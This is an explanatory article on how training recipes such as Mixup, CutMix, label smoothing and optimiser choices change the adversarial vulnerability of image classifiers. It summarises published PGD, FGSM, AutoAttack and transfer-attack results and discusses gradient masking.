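# How training recipes change the adversarial vulnerability of vision models

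## What is a training recipe, and how is adversarial vulnerability measured?

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "zebra" or "fire truck". Researchers usually compare classifiers on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 classes, or on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set with 10 classes. The two main types of classifier are convolutional networks (CNNs) and vision transformers (ViTs). CNNs, such as the 50-layer ResNet-50 of 2015, slide small filters across the image. ViTs cut the image into patches and pass information between all pairs of patches using a mechanism called attention.

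A network's architecture is the layout of its layers and connections. Its numerical weights come from training, and the same architecture can be trained in very different ways. The training recipe is the full set of choices made in training: the data and the random changes made to it (augmentation), the labels, the type of supervision, the optimiser, its schedule and the length of the run. *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021) expresses a model's accuracy as a function f(A, T, N) of its architecture A, its training setting T and measurement noise N. The paper is about accuracy on ordinary photographs, but the same three terms apply to a model's resistance to attack.

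### Adversarial examples and the budget

A small, deliberately chosen change to the pixels can make a classifier return a wrong label for a picture that looks unaltered to a person. The changed picture is an adversarial example. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a review of more than a hundred attacks, give the usual formal statement. The classifier f labels the original image x correctly as y, and the attacker looks for a nearby image x′ that makes the loss as large as possible:

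$$\max_{x'} \; \mathcal{L}(f(x'), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Training reduces the loss $\mathcal{L}$, which is large when the network gives little probability to the right label. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change the attacker may make. Under the L∞ norm used here, the limit applies to each pixel value separately. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the attacker change each value by at most 8 levels. Some studies instead use the L2 norm, which limits the total length of the perturbation, so the attacker can concentrate it on a few pixels.

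Clean accuracy is accuracy on unchanged images. Robust accuracy is accuracy under a particular attack at a particular budget, and the figure means little unless both are stated.

### White-box attacks and PGD

In a white-box attack the attacker has the model's weights and can compute its gradients. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which, despite its name, climbs the loss. It starts from the original image, or more often from a random point within the budget, and repeats one update:

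$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x_t), y)\big)\Big)$$

For each pixel value, the gradient gives the direction in which a small change raises the loss. The sign function keeps that direction but discards the gradient's magnitude, so every value moves by the same step α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that is more than ε from the original or outside the valid brightness range.

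Measured vulnerability depends heavily on the number of attack steps, and a single-step attack can make a model look much more robust than it is. Wang and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 at ε = 16/255 on 1,000 ImageNet-style images. A single step of full size (the fast gradient sign method, FGSM) fooled the model on 49.2% of them. Ten steps of 1.6/255 from the unperturbed image (I-FGSM, which is PGD without the random start) fooled it on 99.6%.

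Hwang, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability*, note that PGD, a strong attack, easily pushes accuracy to nearly zero on any model not trained to resist attacks. Two such models with quite different recipes can therefore both score about zero at a budget of 8/255, which makes the comparison uninformative. Any differences between them show up at smaller budgets, or in the smallest perturbation needed to fool the model on each image.

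### Gradient masking and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy under any one attack is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because a better attack might find adversarial examples that the first one missed. One reason an attack can miss them is gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist close to the image but the gradients do not lead to them. For example, if a network's raw outputs (its logits) are so large that the probability of the right class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient of the loss is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Multiplying all the logits of a weak model by a large constant would produce this effect without changing any predictions. A non-differentiable preprocessing step or a very jagged loss surface can also mask gradients.

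Gradient masking has some warning signs. Adversarial examples made on another model may succeed where white-box PGD fails, or an attack that uses no gradients may beat one that does. Accuracy that stays well above zero at enormous perturbation budgets is also suspicious. Recipes produce networks that differ in confidence, so masking could affect a comparison of recipes even when nobody intended to build a defence.

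Researchers use AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, to check robustness. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One of these replaces the usual loss with a ratio of differences between logits, which stays the same when all logits are scaled by a common factor and so avoids the failure just described. The third attack searches for the smallest perturbation that crosses a decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps the ones that help, without using gradients. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. The user has no parameters to tune, so poorly chosen settings can't accidentally make a model look more robust than it is. An unusual model may still require an attack designed for it.

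### Being fooled and fooling others

Adversarial examples made on one model often fool another. In a transfer attack, the attacker makes the examples on a surrogate model and tries them on a target model whose gradients the attacker cannot access.

Imagine a square table of attack success rates, with one row for each surrogate and one column for each target. For a given model, the table holds separate answers to separate questions:

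- White-box vulnerability is the entry on the diagonal, where surrogate and target are the same model. It measures how easily the model's own gradients can be used against it.
- Vulnerability as a target is the rest of the model's column, and measures how often examples made on other models fool it.
- Strength as a surrogate is the rest of the model's row, and measures how often examples made on it fool other models.

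Writers often use "robust" or "transferable" for any of these measures, but the measures can give different results. Wang and colleagues ran a ten-step attack on ResNet-50 that was twice as successful as FGSM on ResNet-50 itself. But its examples fooled a VGG-16 (an older CNN) on only 36.5% of images, compared with 54.6% for FGSM, and a ViT on 7.5%, compared with 11.9% for FGSM. A plausible explanation is that repeated steps fit the perturbation to peculiarities of the surrogate.

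The ViT is still vulnerable despite the 7.5% transfer rate. White-box PGD fools an ordinary ViT just as it fools other ordinary models, and a different attack algorithm, GRA, reached 46.3% on the ViT with the same ResNet-50 surrogate and the same budget. Transfer rates depend on the surrogate, the target and the attack, so any claim that a recipe makes models "harder to transfer to" needs to specify the surrogates.

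Two properties help to explain transfer. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, define them for a surrogate F and a target G. Gradient similarity is the cosine between the two models' loss gradients on the same image:

$$\mathcal{S}(x,y) = \frac{\nabla_x \ell_F \cdot \nabla_x \ell_G}{\|\nabla_x \ell_F\|_2 \, \|\nabla_x \ell_G\|_2}$$

A value near 1 means that a step which raises one model's loss also raises the other's. Input smoothness is measured on a single model, as the average over images of the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels. This eigenvalue measures curvature, so a smoother model has a smaller value, and its gradient changes less as the image changes.

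### Which images count

An attack success rate also depends on which images are counted. In the review by Wang and colleagues, it is the share of all adversarial examples that the target model mislabels. Zhang, Hu and colleagues count a success only if both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the perturbed one. Hwang and colleagues also consider only images that both models label correctly when clean, but they count a success whenever the target mislabels the perturbed version, even if the other model does not. They average the rates for the two directions of transfer to get a similarity score called SAT.

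The choice of rule alone can change the reported success rate. If a target mislabels 200 of 1,000 clean images and the perturbations have no effect, the success rate is 20% under the first rule and zero under the other two. A similar effect may appear in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, where one adversarially trained target has error rates of 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6% under three attacks that differ widely in strength on other targets. Such similar rates suggest that the target would have misclassified many of those images without an attack. Since recipes change clean accuracy by several points, a comparison of recipes needs a rule that excludes errors the target already makes on clean images.

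### The ingredients of a recipe

The oldest augmentations are a random crop, resized to the input size, and a horizontal flip. Mixup goes further and blends two training images along with their labels. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, define it as

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j, \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha,\alpha)$$

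where a label y is a list with 1 for the right class and 0 elsewhere. With α = 1 every mixing proportion is equally likely; with α = 0.2 most blends consist almost entirely of one image.

CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area:

$$\tilde{x} = M \odot x_i + (1-M)\odot x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda) y_j$$

Here M is a mask of ones and zeros, λ is the fraction of ones, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Cutout blanks a random square of the image and leaves the label unchanged. Random erasing is similar but fills a random rectangle, typically with noise.

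Label smoothing changes only the target. The right class gets probability 1 − s instead of 1, and the other classes share the remaining s, which is commonly 0.1. This discourages the model from making extremely confident predictions.

Other recipes use no human labels in the first stage of training. In masked autoencoding, the training program hides a large share of each image's patches, and the network learns to reconstruct them from the rest. Contrastive learning trains the network to give similar internal features to two augmented versions of the same image and dissimilar features to different images. After either kind of pretraining, users train a classifier on the network's frozen features (linear probing) or continue training the whole network on labeled images (fine-tuning).

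Distillation trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In the usual soft form, given in *Training data-efficient image transformers & distillation through attention* (2020), the loss is

$$(1-\beta)\,\mathrm{CE}\big(\psi(Z_s), y\big) + \beta\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\psi(Z_s/\tau), \psi(Z_t/\tau)\big)$$

where $Z_s$ and $Z_t$ are the logits of student and teacher, ψ turns logits into probabilities, CE is the cross-entropy with the true label, and KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities lie apart. The temperature τ flattens the probabilities so that the teacher's ranking of wrong classes carries weight. The hard form drops the KL term and treats the teacher's top choice as a second true label.

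The optimiser turns gradients into weight updates. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) steps against the gradient, usually with momentum, a running average of past steps. AdamW divides the step for each weight by the typical size of its recent gradients, and LAMB also rescales the step for each layer, which helps with large batches. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which discourages large values. The effect of its coefficient depends on the learning rate and on how the optimiser applies it, so a coefficient of 0.0001 under SGD cannot be compared directly with one of 0.05 under AdamW.

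The learning rate sets the size of the steps. A step schedule holds it constant and cuts it at fixed points, classically by a factor of 10 every 30 epochs (an epoch is one pass over the training data). A cosine schedule lowers it smoothly from its peak $\eta_0$ over T steps:

$$\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta_0\,\big(1 + \cos(\pi t/T)\big)$$

Many recipes begin this with a few epochs of warm-up, in which the rate rises from near zero. The best peak rate depends on the schedule. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet, *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (2025) reports that the best base rate for a cosine schedule is about twice the best rate for one that stays flat and falls only at the end. Comparing two schedules at the same rate therefore puts one of them at a disadvantage.

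### Published recipes side by side

The classic recipe goes back to *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced ResNets. DeiT (2020) showed that a ViT trained only on ImageNet could match CNNs, given heavy augmentation. Wightman and colleagues then applied similar ingredients to the unmodified ResNet-50 in three versions, A1 to A3, for different computing budgets. *DeiT III* (Touvron, Cord and Jégou, 2022) built on that work to train ViTs. The classic column below shows the PyTorch library's version, as Wightman and colleagues list it, and the DeiT III column shows the recipe for ImageNet without extra data.

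| | Classic ResNet-50 | DeiT | DeiT III | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs | 90 | 300 | 400 (or 800) | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Training resolution | 224 | 224 | 224 by default | 224 | 224 | 160 |
| Batch size | 256 | 1024 | 2048 | 2048 | 2048 | 2048 |
| Optimiser | SGD, momentum | AdamW | LAMB | LAMB | LAMB | LAMB |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.008 |
| Schedule | step | cosine | cosine | cosine | cosine | cosine |
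| Weight decay | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Loss | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | binary cross-entropy | binary cross-entropy | binary cross-entropy | binary cross-entropy |
| Label smoothing | none | 0.1 | none | 0.1 | none | none |
| Mixup α | none | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CutMix α | none | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Other augmentation, beyond crop and flip | none | RandAugment, random erasing | 3-Augment, colour jitter | RandAugment | RandAugment | RandAugment |
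| Stochastic depth | none | 0.1 | varies with model size | 0.05 | 0.05 | none |
| Repeated augmentation | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Clean accuracy, ImageNet | 76.1% (ResNet-50) | 81.8% (ViT-B) | 83.1% (ViT-B, 400 epochs) | 80.4% (ResNet-50) | 79.8% (ResNet-50) | 78.1% (ResNet-50) |

RandAugment applies randomly chosen operations such as rotations and colour shifts. 3-Augment applies greyscale, solarisation (inverting bright pixels) or blur to each image. Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random during training. Repeated augmentation puts several altered copies of an image into the same batch. DeiT uses three copies, so each of its 300 epochs covers only a third of the distinct images.

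A few entries need explanation. The DeiT paper labels its Mixup and CutMix values as probabilities, while both later papers list the same numbers as α. The original ResNet paper describes up to 600,000 updates at batch size 256, or about 120 epochs, with the learning rate cut whenever the error stopped falling; the 90-epoch version came later. With binary cross-entropy, the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. Wightman and colleagues set the target to 1 for both classes in a mixed image, so their Mixup labels do not follow the formula above. DeiT III also includes LayerScale, a set of learned multipliers on each layer's output, which is strictly an addition to the architecture, though Touvron and colleagues list it as part of the training procedure.

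The same ResNet-50 reaches 76.1% accuracy with the classic recipe, 78.4% with the DeiT recipe and 80.4% with A1. Chance explains little of these gaps. Over 100 random seeds with A2, Wightman and colleagues found a range from 79.50% to 79.98% and a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But nearly every row of the table changes between the classic recipe and A1, so the total gain doesn't show which ingredient was responsible.

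Changing one ingredient at a time does not fully solve this, because the ingredients' effects depend on one another. When the DeiT team replaced only AdamW with SGD, ViT-B's accuracy fell from 81.8% to 74.5%, and they warn that the other settings may not have suited the change. Wightman and colleagues had trouble getting SGD to converge with binary cross-entropy. Mixup's benefit varies with training length. In the original experiments, adding Mixup cut ResNet-50's error from 23.5% to 23.3% when training lasted 90 epochs, and from 23.6% to 22.1% when it lasted 200.

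A shared recipe can also favour one architecture. Wightman and colleagues tuned A2 for ResNet-50 and a second recipe, T2, for DeiT-S, a ViT of about the same size, with the same number of epochs and the same batch size. ResNet-50 was more accurate under A2 (79.9% to 79.6%), while DeiT-S was more accurate under T2 (80.4% to 79.2%). These are clean accuracies, and robust accuracy may not follow the same pattern, but the experiment suggests that using the same recipe doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between architectures.

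### One architecture name, several models

Most researchers who test attacks download a checkpoint, a file of trained weights, instead of training a network themselves. They cannot tell from the architecture's name which recipe produced the weights.

Torchvision, PyTorch's image library, supplies two sets of ImageNet weights for the same ResNet-50 architecture. PyTorch reports 76.130% accuracy for the old set and 80.858% for the new one, and credits the improvement to a new training recipe. The new set is the default. PyTorch also warns that the "best available" weights may change between versions, so a script that requests them could attack a different model after a software update.

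The timm library offers even more variety. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.a1_in1k* describes a network trained with the A1 recipe, which uses the LAMB optimiser, binary cross-entropy and a cosine schedule with warm-up. Hugging Face's *Model card for resnet50.ra_in1k* describes one trained with RandAugment, the RMSProp optimiser, weight averaging and a stepped schedule. Both cards list 25.6 million parameters and 4.1 billion multiply-add operations per image. The suffix after the dot distinguishes the two, so readers can't tell which network was attacked if a paper calls it only "a pretrained ResNet-50".

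The classic recipe remains in use alongside the newer ones. *Layerwise LQR for Geometry-Aware Optimization of Deep Networks* (2026) trains its ResNet-50 baseline for 100 epochs with SGD, a learning rate that starts at 0.1 and decays piecewise, and weight decay of 0.0001. This setup differs from the 2015 settings mainly in adding label smoothing and a warm-up.

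## Do Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing make a model harder to fool?

Mixup, CutMix and label smoothing account for much of the difference between the classic ResNet-50 recipe and the newer ones. Engineers add them mainly to improve clean accuracy, but papers since 2017 have also credited them with making models more robust. Models trained with them withstand single-step attacks far better than those trained with ordinary labels. Attacks with many steps remove most or all of that advantage, and in one set of experiments Mixup made the model easier to fool.

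### The original Mixup test

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues tested robustness in the paper that introduced Mixup. They trained three ResNet-101 networks on ImageNet, two in the standard way and one with Mixup, and let the attacker change each pixel value by up to 4 levels (ε = 4/255). The attacks were FGSM, which takes one step, and I-FGSM with ten equal steps. In the white-box test, they attacked one standard model and the Mixup model, each using its own gradients. In the transfer test, they made adversarial examples on one standard model and tried them on the other two models.

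The table gives the share of images that each model got wrong. Top-5 error counts an image as wrong only if the right class is missing from the model's five best guesses.

| Attack | Standard, top-1 error | Mixup, top-1 error | Standard, top-5 error | Mixup, top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box FGSM | 90.7% | 75.2% | 63.1% | 49.1% |
| White-box I-FGSM | 99.9% | 99.6% | 93.4% | 95.8% |
| Transferred FGSM | 57.0% | 46.0% | 24.8% | 17.4% |
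| Transferred I-FGSM | 57.3% | 40.9% | 18.1% | 11.8% |

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues describe their Mixup model as 2.7 times more robust to white-box FGSM than the standard model. That figure is the ratio of the Mixup model's accuracy, 24.8%, to the standard model's, 9.3%, and the Mixup model still got about three quarters of the images wrong. Such ratios mean little when both accuracies are close to zero. Under white-box I-FGSM, the Mixup model classified 0.4% of the images correctly and the standard model 0.1%, which would make the Mixup model four times as robust by the same calculation. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that neither model is robust to I-FGSM, and the Mixup model's top-5 error under that attack was slightly higher than the standard model's.

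Mixup looks better in the transfer results, but the experiment's design favours it. The surrogate was trained with the same recipe as the standard target, and perturbations may carry over more easily between models that share a recipe. A surrogate trained with Mixup would have helped to separate this effect from real robustness.

### Later tests with a single step

*CutMix* (2019) reports a similar white-box FGSM test on four ImageNet ResNet-50s. Accuracy under attack was 8.2% for the baseline, 11.5% with Cutout, 24.4% with Mixup and 31.0% with CutMix. CutMix raised clean accuracy only from 76.3% to 78.6%, so better classification of clean images can't explain its 23-point gain under attack. Cutout, the only one of the three augmentations that doesn't change the labels, helped least. This suggests that the softened labels matter at least as much as the altered pixels, though the experiment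 did not vary the two separately.

Single-step tests remained common for years afterwards. *Adversarial AutoMixup* (2023) compares several Mixup variants under FGSM at 8/255 and claims a significant improvement for its own. *Region Mixup* (2024) also uses only FGSM, arguing that PGD is strong enough to make any measured gain less relevant in practice. But if a gain disappears when the attacker takes ten steps instead of one, it offers little protection, since the extra steps take almost no extra effort for an attacker with white-box access.

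A training change can make a model more robust to weak attacks but less robust to strong ones. *Observations on K-image Expansion of Image-Mixing Augmentation for Classification* (2021) tested a version of CutMix that can combine more than two images. On ImageNet, this version did better than ordinary CutMix against grey-box and black-box attacks, in which the attacker has limited or no access to the model. The paper suggests that noisier labels made the new version weaker against white-box attacks.

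### Why Mixup could help against one step

Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, give a mathematical reason to expect some benefit. Their robustness result covers two classes, with a label y of 0 or 1. The network produces one score f(x), and the logistic function turns it into a probability g for class 1. The loss is

$$\ell = \log\big(1 + e^{f(x)}\big) - y\,f(x)$$

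The label enters this loss linearly. The loss for a label of 0.7 is therefore 0.7 times the loss for label 1 plus 0.3 times the loss for label 0, all on the same mixed image. Since training mixes every pair of images in both orders, the terms can be regrouped so that each image keeps its own hard label. What remains of Mixup is a particular kind of noise, which moves the image part of the way towards another training image r:

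$$x_i \;\rightarrow\; x_i + (1-\lambda)(r - x_i), \qquad \lambda \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha+1, \alpha)$$

The average move is α/(2α + 1) of the distance to the other image. This is one third for α = 1, the CIFAR-10 setting in the original paper, and one seventh for α = 0.2.

The next step is to expand the loss around the original image, as if the move were small. Write a for the average of 1 − λ, b for the average of (1 − λ)², and r̄ for the average training image. To second order, the Mixup loss equals the standard loss plus three terms:

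$$R_1 = \frac{a}{n}\sum_i (g_i - y_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^\top(\bar r - x_i)$$

$$R_2 = \frac{b}{2n}\sum_i g_i(1-g_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[\big(\nabla f(x_i)^\top (r-x_i)\big)^2\Big]$$

$$R_3 = \frac{b}{2n}\sum_i (g_i - y_i)\;\mathbb{E}_r\Big[(r-x_i)^\top \nabla^2 f(x_i)\,(r-x_i)\Big]$$

R₁ depends on how fast the score changes from the image towards the average training image, and it counts most where the model is still wrong or unsure. R₂ penalises steep changes in the score towards other training images. R₃ depends on the score's curvature, so it vanishes for networks built from ReLU units and max-pooling, whose output is piecewise linear.

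Now compare this with the loss under attack. If the attacker can move the image by a distance η under the L2 norm, the worst-case loss is, again to second order,

$$\ell + \eta\,|g - y|\,\|\nabla f\|_2 + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,g(1-g)\,\|\nabla f\|_2^2$$

Its two extra terms have the same form as R₁ and R₂. When the training images average to zero, the expanded Mixup loss is at least as large as this adversarial loss for a budget of

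$$\eta_i = a\,\|x_i\|_2\,\big|\cos(\nabla f(x_i),\, x_i)\big|$$

Making the Mixup loss small therefore makes the approximate adversarial loss small too. The proof needs some further conditions:

- The network is fully connected, uses ReLU or max-pooling and has no bias terms, so that f(x) equals the gradient at x multiplied by x.
- The model already classifies every training image correctly.
- No training image has a length close to zero.

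The bound relates two second-order approximations. Zhang, Deng and colleagues checked that these track the true losses, using logistic regression and a two-layer network on a toy dataset of points in the plane. The approximations assume small changes to the input, but Mixup can move a photograph a third of the way to another, so the match on toy data may not carry over to ImageNet. The bound may also be loose, because the Mixup loss stays above zero even when a prediction exactly matches a 60/40 label.

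The size of the protected budget depends on the cosine between the image and the gradient. In an experiment with 100 random points in 10 dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, and several points had values above 0.8. A 224-pixel colour photograph has 150,528 dimensions, and the theory does not predict the cosine for images of that size. If the cosine were 0.061 for centred images whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 57 levels, the budget at α = 0.2 would be about half a brightness level per pixel value, compared with the 4 levels allowed in the original Mixup test.

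Zhang, Deng and colleagues make a similarly limited claim. They say that Mixup can protect against small attacks, which tend to take a single step, and leave PGD to future work. In their image experiment, they used FGSM to attack two WideResNets (a wider type of ResNet) trained on photographs of house numbers. The Mixup model was more accurate on 1,000 attacked images.

R₂ penalises steepness only along directions that lead to other training images, but an attacker can choose any direction. Photographs barely differ from one another along some patterns of fine noise, so R₂ puts almost no penalty on steepness in those directions.

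### What happens with more steps

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues (2020) ran a more demanding test in *On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk*. They trained ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs with one type of augmentation at a time: Mixup with α = 1, classical augmentation (crops, flips, slight rotations and colour changes), or synthetic images from generative adversarial networks (GANs). They varied the probability of augmenting each image from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and used three random seeds for each setting. They measured the error rate under PGD attacks of 10 or 100 steps, with L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5 and L∞ budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

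Mixup lowered the error on clean images, though less than classical augmentation did. Under attack, the Mixup models had the highest error rate in every test, and their error rose with the probability of mixing.

Classical augmentation, such as crops and flips, had a less consistent effect, which depended on the attack's norm and number of steps. Under L∞ attacks, models trained with more augmentation made fewer errors. Under L2 attacks, errors did not increase with augmentation at 10 steps but did at 100, although Mixup was still worse.

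Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also drew 1,000 random points at a fixed distance from each test image and counted how often the prediction changed. It changed most often for the Mixup models. Gradient masking can't explain this result, since the procedure never computes a gradient. However, random points are much weaker than adversarial ones, so the check supports the PGD result but doesn't measure the same thing.

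*FMix* (Harris, Marcu and colleagues, 2020) tested Mixup and CutMix on top of standard augmentation, as most recipes do. Harris and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 five times for each recipe and attacked it with FGSM, plain gradient descent, PGD, random uniform noise and DeepFool, which searches for the nearest decision boundary. Mixup helped against DeepFool and uniform noise. But neither Mixup nor CutMix brought a general improvement when they counted an image as robustly classified only if all five attacks failed on it, as AutoAttack does. Their five attacks lack AutoAttack's automatic step sizes and gradient-free search, so a full AutoAttack run might well have found more errors.

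### Reconciling the results

The number of attack steps explains most of the disagreement. Training that flattens the loss around each image, or curves it so that the first gradient is misleading, will make the one-step FGSM attack fail more often. PGD can correct its direction because it recomputes the gradient after every small step. The Mixup paper already showed this pattern, with an advantage of 15.5 points under one step and 0.3 points under ten.

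This explains why the benefit disappears, but not why Mixup did worse than no augmentation in the experiments of Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues. Part of the reason is that the attack budgets differ. At 4/255 with ten steps, both of the original ImageNet models were wrong on nearly every image, so a modest difference in either direction would not have shown up. An L2 budget of 0.25 on CIFAR-10 is much smaller, about 1.2/255 per value when spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, and models still differ at that level.

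The recipes also differed in classical augmentation, such as crops and flips. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues point out that the original Mixup models used it, while theirs used Mixup alone. Their comparison is still fair for Mixup by itself, because their models at probability 0 had no augmentation either. But classical augmentation might cancel the harm from Mixup. The results of Harris and colleagues fit that explanation, as does the finding that Mixup models handled random noise better in one study and worse in the other. Neither study varied Mixup and classical augmentation together, so this remains a guess.

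### Label smoothing and the logit gap

Label smoothing leaves the images alone, which makes its effect easier to work out. Suppose a recipe takes probability p from the true class and shares it equally among the other m − 1 classes (p is the s of the previous section). Cross-entropy is lowest when the network's probabilities match the label exactly, with 1 − p on the true class and p/(m − 1) on each of the others. Probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits, so the gap between the true logit and any other logit at this optimum is

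$$z_{\text{true}} - z_{\text{other}} = \log\frac{(1-p)(m-1)}{p}$$

For p = 0.1, the gap is log 81, or about 4.4, with 10 classes and log 8,991, or about 9.1, with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The gap is larger on ImageNet because each wrong class receives a probability of only about 0.0001.

With hard labels, p is zero and no finite gap is optimal, so training keeps pushing the true logit up, though more and more weakly. With smoothed labels, training pushes the logit back down once the gap passes the optimum. In *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found that logits in CIFAR-10 networks ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing and from −0.55 to 4.5 with a smoothing factor of 0.1.

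Modest smoothing can even help the attacker. The gradient that PGD follows is scaled by the probability the model gives to the wrong classes. This probability is 0.1 for a smoothed model at its optimum, but about 0.00000002 for an unsmoothed ten-class model whose correct logit is 20 above the others, which is small enough for rounding to cause errors. Label smoothing therefore tends to prevent the gradient masking that very large logits produce.

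How far an attacker must move the image depends on more than the gap. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019), in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, approximate the network as linear near the image. A step of size ε on every pixel value, in the most damaging direction, then shrinks the gap by ε times the summed absolute difference between the two logits' gradients. The smallest perturbation that changes the prediction is

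$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{G}{\|\nabla_x G\|_1}, \qquad G = z_y - z_{\bar y}$$

where y is the true class and ȳ is another class. G is the logit gap, and Shafahi and colleagues call the denominator the gradient gap.

We can't infer robustness from a smaller logit gap alone, because label smoothing also changes the gradient gap. Dividing all of a model's logits by five would shrink both gaps equally, and the same perturbations would still fool it. For example, if a model has a logit gap of 20 and a gradient gap of 2,000, an attacker can fool it with a perturbation of 20/2,000 = 0.01 (about 2.6/255). If smoothing reduces the logit gap to 4.4 and the gradient gap to 440, the attacker still needs 0.01. If the gradient gap falls only to 880, the attacker needs half as much, and if it falls to 220, twice as much.

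Shafahi and colleagues measured the logit gap and the gradient gap on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. With label smoothing alone, the smaller logit gap cancelled the benefit of the smaller gradient gap, and robustness fell very slightly. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images shrank the gradient gap much further, so the smaller logit gap no longer cancelled the benefit. On CIFAR-10, they report that networks trained with noise and penalties of this kind reached about 50% accuracy under iterative white-box attacks, compared with about 47% for adversarial training.

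The formula is only a rough guide when perturbations are large. For adversarially trained networks, its accuracy prediction was close on CIFAR-10 (55.0%, compared with a measured 56.2%) but much too low on MNIST (56.7%, compared with a measured 95.3%).

*Adversarial Robustness via Label-Smoothing* (2019) argues that label smoothing makes models more robust, "at least against gradient-based attack methods", because it reduces the gradient gap. The qualification matters because gradient masking would also make a model appear robust to these attacks.

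### Label-smoothed models under stronger attacks

*Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods* (2019) reports that label smoothing with a strength of just 0.01 raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under FGSM, a one-step attack, from 6.1% to 38.3% without adversarial training. Accuracy under PGD, a multi-step attack, rose much more gradually. Changing the labels by one percent probably made the nearest adversarial examples harder to find in one step rather than moving them far away.

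Fu and colleagues tested extreme label smoothing on a WideResNet, which they attacked using 20-step PGD with a budget of 8/255. Accuracy under attack rose noticeably once the smoothing factor passed 0.3 and peaked at 0.9. Their factor spreads probability over all ten classes, including the true one, so at 0.9 the true class has a probability of 0.19 and every other class has 0.09. The optimal logit gap between the true class and any other is then only 0.75. They compared the smoothed network with one from standard adversarial training.

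| Attack | Accuracy with label smoothing (0.9) | Accuracy with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | 94.74% | 86.83% |
| FGSM | 67.17% | 56.88% |
| PGD, 10 steps | 64.01% | 52.32% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 74.83% | 51.24% |
| PGD, 40 steps | 73.15% | 51.14% |
| MultiTargeted, 18 restarts | 25.02% | 50.34% |
| APGD-CE | 6.86% | 49.35% |
| ODI, 20 restarts | 0.15% | 49.13% |

Under PGD alone, label smoothing beats adversarial training by about 12 points at 10 steps and by more than 20 at 20 or 40 steps, and it barely reduces clean accuracy. The ranking reverses under the attacks in the last three rows. MultiTargeted targets a different wrong class on each restart. APGD-CE is the AutoAttack version of PGD that keeps the cross-entropy loss. ODI begins each restart from a point chosen to produce varied logits. The adversarially trained network's accuracy is about two points lower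 under these attacks than under 20-step PGD, while the smoothed network loses nearly all of its accuracy.

The PGD results were already suspect because FGSM, with one large step, fooled the smoothed network more often than PGD did with 20 small ones. This should not happen when gradients are informative. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with a margin loss, which compares logits directly, left accuracy at 74.10%, so the loss was not the main problem. Fu and colleagues think that small steps keep following a bad local direction, and that larger steps or new starting points escape it. They also found that the smoothed network could not withstand adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary model, which is another classic sign of gradient masking.

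Fu and colleagues label the APGD-CE column as AutoAttack, but APGD-CE is only one of AutoAttack's four attacks. Running all four could only have lowered the 6.86%.

This failure occurs with far more smoothing than ordinary recipes use. In tests by Fu and colleagues, PGD accuracy had barely risen at the usual smoothing of 0.1, so there was little apparent robustness to question. Kurakin and colleagues had earlier found that a small amount of label smoothing lowered robustness on ImageNet by roughly 1%. Heavy smoothing can still make evaluations misleading, and *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) shows that it can mask gradients even when combined with adversarial training.

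## Why do some recipes produce adversarial examples that transfer better?

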